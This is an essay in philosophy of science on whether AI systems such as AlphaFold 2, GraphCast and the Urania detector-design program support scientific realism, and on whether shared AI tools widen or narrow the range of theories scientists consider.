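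Their main case is AlphaFold 2, a system from Google DeepMind that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. It learned mainly from a database of protein structures that scientists had already solved. Its first stage compares a new sequence with evolutionarily related ones and works out which parts of the protein are probably close together. Its designers call the result a "concrete structural hypothesis". A second stage turns this into positions for the protein's backbone and side chains, and the system refines the hypothesis as it goes. In a 2020 competition that compared predictions with experimentally determined structures, AlphaFold 2's median backbone error was 0.96 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), compared with 2.8 for the runner-up.

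Rowbottom and his co-authors argue that AlphaFold 2 would be unlikely to perform as well as it does if it systematically misrepresented proteins, for instance by breaking the rules of geometry. This is convincing about the shapes it produces, which scientists can check, but less convincing about the earlier steps in the calculation. The authors admit that little is known about which hypotheses AlphaFold 2 has learned, and say that their argument would show that it represents proteins accurately, but not how.

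They argue that if the standard no miracles argument is sound, the AI version is too, and that the two "stand or fall together". They do not claim that AlphaFold 2 represents proteins accurately. They point out that an anti-realist could reject the conclusion about AI and therefore reject the standard argument too. This would suit Rowbottom, but it would only persuade people who find the conclusion about AI hard to believe. A realist who already thinks that AlphaFold 2 has learned something true about proteins will readily accept both arguments.

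Scientists who use AI may not care whether it gives them accurate representations. The authors say these scientists often have goals an instrumentalist would like, such as accurate predictions that use few resources. Michael Stuart reports something similar in a chapter for a forthcoming book on AI in science, edited by Curtis-Trudel, Rowbottom and David Barack. The space scientists in the chapter's study mostly wanted to know whether AI could help them solve specific problems. But if the no miracles argument works, people who only want good predictions may end up with accurate representations anyway.

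### From representation to quasi-representation

Some philosophers would reject the argument at the step about representation. Kieval, in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, argues that a generic network trained on data with few theoretical assumptions isn't a scientific representation, however well it predicts. Scientists using an ordinary model treat its parts as standing for parts of the world and reason from one to the other. With a generic network, they just run the calculation. Kieval makes an exception for networks whose designers built knowledge of the subject into the architecture. AlphaFold 2 probably qualifies, since its designers built in geometric constraints and a way of using evolutionary relationships. So Kieval's objection may not apply to the main example Rowbottom and his co-authors use, but it may limit how far they can generalise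 from it.

The 2024 paper also seems to contain a tension. Rowbottom and his co-authors say that AlphaFold 2's accuracy would explain its success even if it had no training history and had simply appeared on DeepMind's servers. But on some of the naturalistic theories of aboutness they appeal to, a state is about whatever evolution or learning gave it the function of tracking. On those theories, an AlphaFold 2 with no history would not represent anything, although it would predict just as well. Its success would then need some other explanation, which would presumably also work for the real AlphaFold 2.

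In the abstract of a talk, *What's hidden inside predictively successful deep learning models?*, Rowbottom raises two doubts about whether the AI argument, as he first stated it, is as plausible as the standard one. He then offers a new version based on what he calls quasi-representation. Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel develop this version in *Explaining AI's successes* (2026), where they define quasi-representations as "entities that would count as representations if they embodied aboutness relations".

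Suppose, to use an example that is not theirs, that the wind blows sand into a pattern that happens to match the streets of London. The pattern isn't about London, because nothing connects it with the city, but you could still use it to find your way around. If it were about London, it would be an accurate map. On the new argument, an AI system's predictive success is evidence that the system contains something like this pattern, whether or not it is about anything.

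Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel apply the idea to GraphCast, a system that learned to forecast the world's weather from historical data instead of from equations written by meteorologists. They need to show only that some states inside GraphCast would represent things like the wind or the air pressure if those states were about them, not that any state actually is. This weaker requirement also removes the problem of the system with no past.

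The new argument is easier to defend because it concludes less. Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel say it is compatible with anti-realism, and with selective realism, which accepts only some parts of successful theories. But that means it gives realists little support. The claim that GraphCast contains quasi-representations may also mean only that something inside GraphCast makes its forecasts come out right, which everyone already believed. Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel defend their argument against the charge of triviality, and its value depends heavily on that defence. The claim is informative only if we learn something from it about the inside of the system that we couldn't have learned from the forecasts alone.

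### Whether science has conceived what an opaque model contains

None of these papers on AI's success is mainly about unconceived alternatives, but they raise a puzzle for that argument. The reasoning from here on is inferred from Rowbottom's work and is not something he says. Suppose AlphaFold 2 contains an accurate hypothesis about how proteins fold, but nobody can state it. The puzzle is whether science has conceived this hypothesis.

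A hypothesis that no scientist has thought of is unconceived in the ordinary sense. Scientists can still use it every day, publish its predictions and test them. If it consists of millions of small adjustments with no simpler description, it may be inconceivable, not just unconceived.

Rowbottom's calculation requires both the hypothesis's likelihood and its prior. Scientists can run an opaque model to see how well it predicts the evidence, but they can't judge how plausible its hypothesis is without knowing what the hypothesis is. They can't even tell whether it is a rival, because it might just be a very detailed application of the chemistry they already accept. So for this calculation, it seems best to call the hypothesis unconceived until someone can describe it well enough to compare it with the accepted theory.

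This gives scientists a reason to look inside such models. The 2024 paper suggests that if its argument is sound, methods for explaining an AI system should uncover the representations the system actually uses, which many don't do. A simplified explanation that matches the system's outputs might be useful, but it could leave the missing hypothesis hidden.

The puzzle is also awkward for realists because, if they accept the AI version of the no miracles argument, a successful opaque model is evidence of an accurate hypothesis nobody has thought of. Stanford needed the history of science to argue for a similar conclusion. But such a hypothesis would threaten realism only if it conflicted with accepted theories, and AlphaFold 2's success gives no sign of a conflict.

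### How often inaccurate systems succeed

Unconceived alternatives also cast doubt on a premise shared by both versions of the argument, that inaccurate theories or systems rarely succeed. A single theory succeeds when the evidence turns out as the theory predicts, so the probability of success if the theory is false is much the same as the probability of the evidence if the theory is false. Rowbottom says we have no good way to estimate that second probability. The 2024 paper's example sets it at 0.1. The table varies this number and keeps the paper's other two, 0.9 and a success rate of 30%.

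| Chance that an inaccurate theory or system succeeds | Share that are accurate | Chance that a successful one is accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

Where success is uncommon, a successful theory can become more likely to be inaccurate than accurate if inaccurate theories succeed 20% of the time instead of 10%. The effect is much smaller where success is common. With an overall success rate of 80%, raising the success rate of inaccurate theories from 10% to 25% only lowers the probability that a successful theory is accurate from 98% to 95%. This favours AI less than it may appear to, because developers are more likely to publish systems that work than ones that don't, so the success rate we see is probably too high.

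The authors support the premise by imagining that AlphaFold 2 violated geometrical constraints, which they rightly say would probably make it fail. But people have already thought of this kind of inaccuracy. The worrying systems get the right answers for reasons nobody has considered. Suppose a network seems to detect a disease from X-rays but actually recognises which hospital took them, and the sicker patients go to one hospital. It would pass every test that used X-rays from the same hospitals.

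Researchers can do more about this problem with neural networks than with theories. They can test a network on pictures from a new hospital, or train hundreds of networks on the same data and see how often those that pass the usual tests later fail. They can't rerun the history of physics hundreds of times to see which theories people come up with. But each new test rules out only the networks that fail it, and researchers still have to think of the test.

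## Whether AI widens or narrows what science considers

Researchers have to think of a test before they can run it, so AI would help if it could come up with tests and rival theories that people miss. Stanford's examples of missed theories all involve human scientists, and a machine might not miss the same ones. But if most scientists come to rely on the same few machines, they may all start missing the same things. None of the arguments below on this question are Rowbottom's, though several bear on his.

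### Searching for missed alternatives

Spelda and Stritecky's *What Can Artificial Intelligence Do for Scientific Realism?* is the most direct attempt to use AI against Stanford's argument. They think people miss alternative theories partly because of ingrained habits of thought, so a machine that works differently could explore what people leave out. They care most about rivals that fit all the present evidence but predict something nobody has observed yet.

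Their method uses two competing neural networks. The generator turns random noise into artificial data, such as pictures of galaxies. The discriminator receives both artificial and real data and estimates which is which. As the discriminator improves, the generator has to produce better fakes, until the discriminator can no longer tell them from real data. If this goes well, the generator has learned the pattern behind the data and can produce examples that might have been observed but weren't. Scientists can then build theories that also account for these possible phenomena, which should make a rival theory less likely to emerge later.

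Spelda and Stritecky admit that such generators often produce only a few kinds of sample. They also accept that nobody can test a complex program thoroughly enough to know in advance how often it will go wrong. Yet they say that at worst the samples corroborate current theories, which seems too optimistic. A generated galaxy isn't an observation, so if the generator has learned the wrong pattern, scientists could adjust their theories to fit things that can't happen.

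A more basic problem is that the generator succeeds by making data that look like the existing data. This works well for filling gaps between observations but poorly for finding a wholly new kind of phenomenon. The generator also produces data rather than theories. Darwin already had plenty of facts about inheritance, and more examples of family resemblance would probably not have led him to a common-cause theory.

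Some philosophers think AI systems are generally limited in how far they can widen what science considers, because their designers build existing concepts into them. Emanuele Ratti argues this about molecular biology, where researchers label the training examples using current concepts and then use current theory to judge whether a surprising output is a mistake. Champion, in *Strong Novelty Regained*, replies that people can label something without understanding it. Seismologists, for example, can say where an aftershock happened without knowing why. A network trained on such labels scored 0.849 at predicting aftershock locations, compared with 0.583 for existing theoretical models and 0.5 for guessing. Researchers then studied its predictions and found three physical quantities that accounted for nearly all the variation in them.

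Champion seems right that old labels don't rule out new ideas. But Champion counts many things as strongly novel, including any output that makes people aware of a truth they had never considered. In one of Champion's cases, economists trained a network on mug shots to predict which defendants judges would release, and found that looking well-groomed or heavy-faced went with a higher predicted chance of release. Apparently nobody had considered these features, but they add a variable to a familiar kind of explanation. Rowbottom's argument is about missing ideas that would drastically change how well confirmed our theories are, and few of Champion's cases involve ideas of that kind.

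### A machine-designed detector

AI has done better with instruments. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, used a computer to search for better gravitational wave detectors. In LIGO's detectors, a beamsplitter divides the light from one laser between two long arms, and a passing wave changes how the returning beams combine. Ten optical elements can be arranged in more than 100 million ways, and physicists have tried very few of them.

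Krenn and colleagues couldn't test every layout, so they simulated a grid of mirrors and beamsplitters with adjustable settings. A mirror set to let all the light through has the same effect as no mirror, so changing the settings also changes the layout. Their program, Urania, starts with thousands of grids, adjusts each one to make the simulated detector more sensitive, and removes parts that make no difference. After about 1.5 million hours of processor time, it had found 50 designs that beat Voyager, a planned next-generation LIGO detector, even after the team had optimised Voyager's settings for the same targets.

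For signals from the aftermath of neutron star mergers, the best design was on average 4.1 times as sensitive. A detector with 4.1 times the range covers about 69 times the volume of space, so it could pick up about 69 times as many events. Most of the designs the team examined share an unusual layout in which two lasers feed the arms from the sides. The team worked out why this layout performs well, but Hanks, the editor of The Debrief, reports that many of the program's other tricks remain baffling.

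These results are simulated, and the simulation assumes the physics that scientists already accept. Urania could therefore find an unconceived instrument but not an unconceived theory of gravity. Such an instrument still matters for Rowbottom's argument, because better detectors could produce evidence that changes how theories compare. Klimesch writes in a talk abstract, *Computational Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, that AI-based design has "biases distinct from those of human experts". This is about the right claim, since a searcher with different blind spots is useful even if it has as many as human experts do.

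### What a proof can rule out

The ordinary method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices (grids of numbers) takes about n³ steps. Researchers had found methods that need only about n^2.37 steps for very large matrices, and many expected the exponent to eventually come down to 2, the lowest possible value because the answer alone contains n² numbers. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the true exponent is 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains that this contradicts the long-standing conjecture that we can multiply matrices almost as fast as we can write down their entries. Doubling the size of the matrices multiplies the work by at least about 4.8 rather than 4.

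The result consists of a method that achieves 9/4 and a proof that no method can do better, including methods nobody has thought of. A valid proof of this kind leaves the catch-all no probability, but scientists can't get anything like it from experiments. However well a theory of gravity does, no observation shows that every unconceived rival would do worse, so the catch-all always keeps some probability.

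AI may not produce surprises at the same pace in every field, partly because some ideas are harder to test than others. An AI system can try a huge number of bad proofs if a computer can quickly reject them. But if it proposes a huge number of theories about dark matter, someone has to find evidence that distinguishes between them.

### Monocultures

The worry that AI narrows science owes much to Messeri and Crockett's *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024). They warn of scientific monocultures, in which one way of doing research crowds out the others. Scientists may come to favour questions that suit AI tools, and to treat the tools as neutral when they carry the assumptions of their developers and training data. Scientists might not notice the narrowing because of what Messeri and Crockett call the "illusion of exploratory breadth", in which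 scientists believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis but are exploring only those that AI tools can test. If this happened, scientists would become more confident that they weren't missing any serious rivals to their theories, while becoming worse at finding such rivals.

Messeri and Crockett give reasons to expect this but don't measure it. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues studied 41.3 million papers published in six natural sciences between 1980 and 2025. They trained a language model to identify papers that used AI from their titles and abstracts, and it found about 311,000, or 0.75%. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers, received 4.84 times more citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

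To measure breadth, the team turned each title and abstract into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar topics lie close together. They then drew samples of AI papers and of other papers, and measured the distance from each sample's centre to its farthest paper. The typical distance was 4.63% smaller for AI papers, and it was smaller in all six sciences and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited one another 22% less than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. The popularity and funding of a topic explained almost none of the clustering, but the amount of available data seemed to matter a lot.

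Hao and colleagues say that they can't fully establish cause and effect. They also compared AI papers with other papers, not science with AI to science without it, so their results don't directly show that science is contracting. Suppose biology papers that don't use AI cover 100 topics, and AI papers cover 10, of which 5 are new. The AI papers cover far fewer topics, but biology as a whole now covers 105. Most of the data also come from before large language models. So the study is good evidence that research using AI clusters where data are plentiful, but weaker evidence that scientists as a whole consider fewer ideas.

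AlphaFold seems to have had the opposite effect. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that after its release, basic research on proteins with no previously known structure rose by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins that already had one. They found no such shift in early drug development so far. AlphaFold may have differed from most AI methods because it supplied predicted structures for proteins that researchers had neglected for lack of data. Most AI methods need a lot of data, so they draw researchers to topics that already have it.

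### Shared blind spots

A calculation that doesn't come from any of these papers shows why it matters whether scientists use the same tools. Suppose ten people look for a certain idea and each has a 0.9 probability of missing it. If they search independently, the probability that all ten miss it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If they all rely on one model and share its blind spots completely, they either all find the idea or all miss it, so that probability stays at 0.9.

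In a more realistic, intermediate case, the idea has a 0.5 probability of lying in the shared model's blind spot, where nobody will find it, and otherwise each person independently misses it with probability 0.8. Each person still has a 0.9 chance of missing it overall.

| Number of searchers | All miss it, independent | All miss it, partly shared blind spot | All miss it, fully shared blind spot |
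|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

In the partly shared case, adding people lowers the figure at first, but no number of people can bring it below 0.5. Godfrey-Smith and Forber reply to Stanford that a community can find what its members individually miss, but this depends on the members having different blind spots.

The calculation doesn't show that shared tools are bad overall. If the model misses the idea with probability 0.3 instead of 0.9, ten people who all copy it do slightly better than ten independent people. Human scientists aren't independent either, since they read the same textbooks and, as Stanford complains, apply to the same cautious grant panels. The best arrangement is probably good models that differ from one another, and some scientists who don't use them.

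### Systems that recommend what to study

Shared blind spots could matter most when AI helps choose research questions. Khosrowi's *Automating Pursuitworthiness* distinguishes systems that carry out tasks scientists have set, such as predicting a protein's shape, from newer ones that recommend what to investigate. One newer system, SciMuse, generated 4,400 research ideas, and 110 research group leaders at Germany's Max Planck Society rated how interesting they were. Nearly a quarter scored 4 or 5 out of 5. SciMuse's developers then trained other systems on these ratings to predict how interesting the experts would find new ideas.

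This is impressive, but the experts rated how interesting each idea was, which doesn't measure how different the ideas were from one another. Thousands of interesting suggestions could be variations on a few themes. A system that predicts what experts like will also tend to repeat their tastes. One trained on physicists' opinions in the 1950s would probably have ranked Bohm's version of quantum mechanics low.

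Khosrowi points out that systems that forecast research trends learn from published work, which leaves out ideas that scientists considered but dropped or couldn't get funded. If scientists or their funders act on a forecast, it can also change what scientists study, which might help make the forecast come true.

Designers can also try to build recommendation systems that widen what science considers. Khosrowi describes one by Jamshid Sourati and James Evans, who also co-wrote the study of 41.3 million papers. The system tracks which researchers have worked on which materials and with whom, and uses this to estimate which discoveries people are likely to make anyway. It can then recommend promising hypotheses that people are unlikely to reach. A system that rewards popularity, however, will probably narrow science.

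### Whether a search can enlarge the space

A program like Urania can find results that its designers had not considered, even if it only searches a space that people have already defined and each of its 50 detectors was in some sense already in the grid. Champion describes a 2017 case in which Krenn's group used a program to search for ways to entangle photons, that is, to link their quantum states. The program could use two crystals. The physicists thought each produced three-dimensional entanglement, so they expected at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions, but the program found a set-up with ten. They then found that this set-up depended on an extra event in which both crystals fire together. They turned this into a general concept and used it to design other experiments.

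It was the physicists who enlarged the space, once they understood the program's output. Physicists had already used the underlying technique in other areas, so this was more a new use of a known idea than a new theory. It still seems like a good example of AI helping people conceive an experiment they had missed.

AI has therefore suggested ideas of at least three of Rowbottom's eight missing kinds, namely instruments, experiments and predictions. It can also suggest new ways to describe observations. Champion mentions astronomers who used 49 measured properties of galaxies to sort them into ten new classes, without deciding the classes beforehand.

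New values are harder for AI to introduce. Urania optimises sensitivity at frequencies that physicists chose, and it can't replace that goal with another. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, want to turn curiosity, surprise and interest into quantities that a machine can maximise. Programmers have already done something like this for video games by rewarding a system for actions whose results it can't yet predict. Such systems learn to play many games without using the score. But people still chose to reward unpredictability, and Krenn and Champion admit that even with more than 4,000 rated ideas they can't explain what makes an idea interesting.

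Even a computer with a fixed objective could help scientists examine their values. It could rank the same theories under thousands of different weightings of simplicity, scope and Kuhn's other virtues, so scientists could see how far their preferred ranking depends on taste. This would help with the disagreement Rowbottom describes, but it wouldn't reveal a sign of truth that nobody has recognised. A language model might propose such a sign, but someone would then have to show that theories with this feature tend to be true.

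### Whether people follow up

A machine's idea makes little difference if nobody works on it. Krenn and Champion say that laboratories have built many machine-designed experiments, but that it usually takes weeks to understand how one works. Mathematicians can be quick to take up a result. OpenAI published the faster matrix multiplication method in October 2026, and Shpilka's *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026) explained it the same month. Khosrowi thinks it is still unclear how widely scientists will adopt systems that recommend research topics.

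In *How deep learning can justify pursuit, and why it matters*, Curtis-Trudel, Roe and Voudouris (2025) measure how worthwhile an idea is to pursue by its expected value for knowledge minus the expected practical cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that idea A has a value of 10 and idea B a value of 8, and that each costs 6 to investigate. A scores 4 and B scores 2, so scientists should work on A. If AI cuts the cost of B to 1, B scores 7 and they should switch, even though they would expect to learn more from A.

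This suggests that science could narrow even if everyone knows about A, because they may have good reason not to pursue it. If AI mostly makes topics with plenty of data easier to study, scientists who each choose sensibly could produce the clustering that Hao and colleagues found. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues also warn that scientists may overestimate how worthwhile some ideas are because deep learning is so quick and easy to use.

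### When a search finds no rival

If AI systems search widely for rivals to an accepted theory and find none, a realist would like to count this in the theory's favour. Richard Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger defend this kind of reasoning in *The No Alternatives Argument* (2015). When scientists try hard to find an alternative and fail, it becomes more likely that few alternatives exist, which makes their current theory more probable. But they may also have failed because the problem is too hard for them, so how much the failure supports the theory depends on how good they are at finding alternatives.

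Using the earlier numbers, suppose there is a 0.5 probability that a serious rival exists, and ten independent searchers would all miss it with probability 0.35. If they find nothing, the probability that a rival exists falls to 0.175 / 0.675, or about 0.26. If all ten share one model's blind spots and would miss it with probability 0.9, it only falls to 0.45 / 0.95, or about 0.47. Finding nothing is no evidence against a rival outside the space being searched, so Urania could run for a century without finding a rival to general relativity and this would not make one less likely to exist.

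So a realist who wants to use AI in this way has to show that the search would probably have found a rival if there were one. Researchers could try to measure this by hiding a known theory. For example, they could train a system only on texts from before 1868 and see whether it produces a common-cause theory of heredity. Microbiologists at Imperial College London ran a somewhat similar test in 2025, when they asked Google's AI co-scientist about a mechanism of gene transfer that they had confirmed but not yet published. Its top-ranked hypothesis matched theirs.

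We can't infer from one success how often such a system would fail, but many tests of this kind could give a rough estimate. That estimate would probably be too low, because researchers can only hide theories that someone has already thought of, and the ones nobody has thought of may be harder to find.
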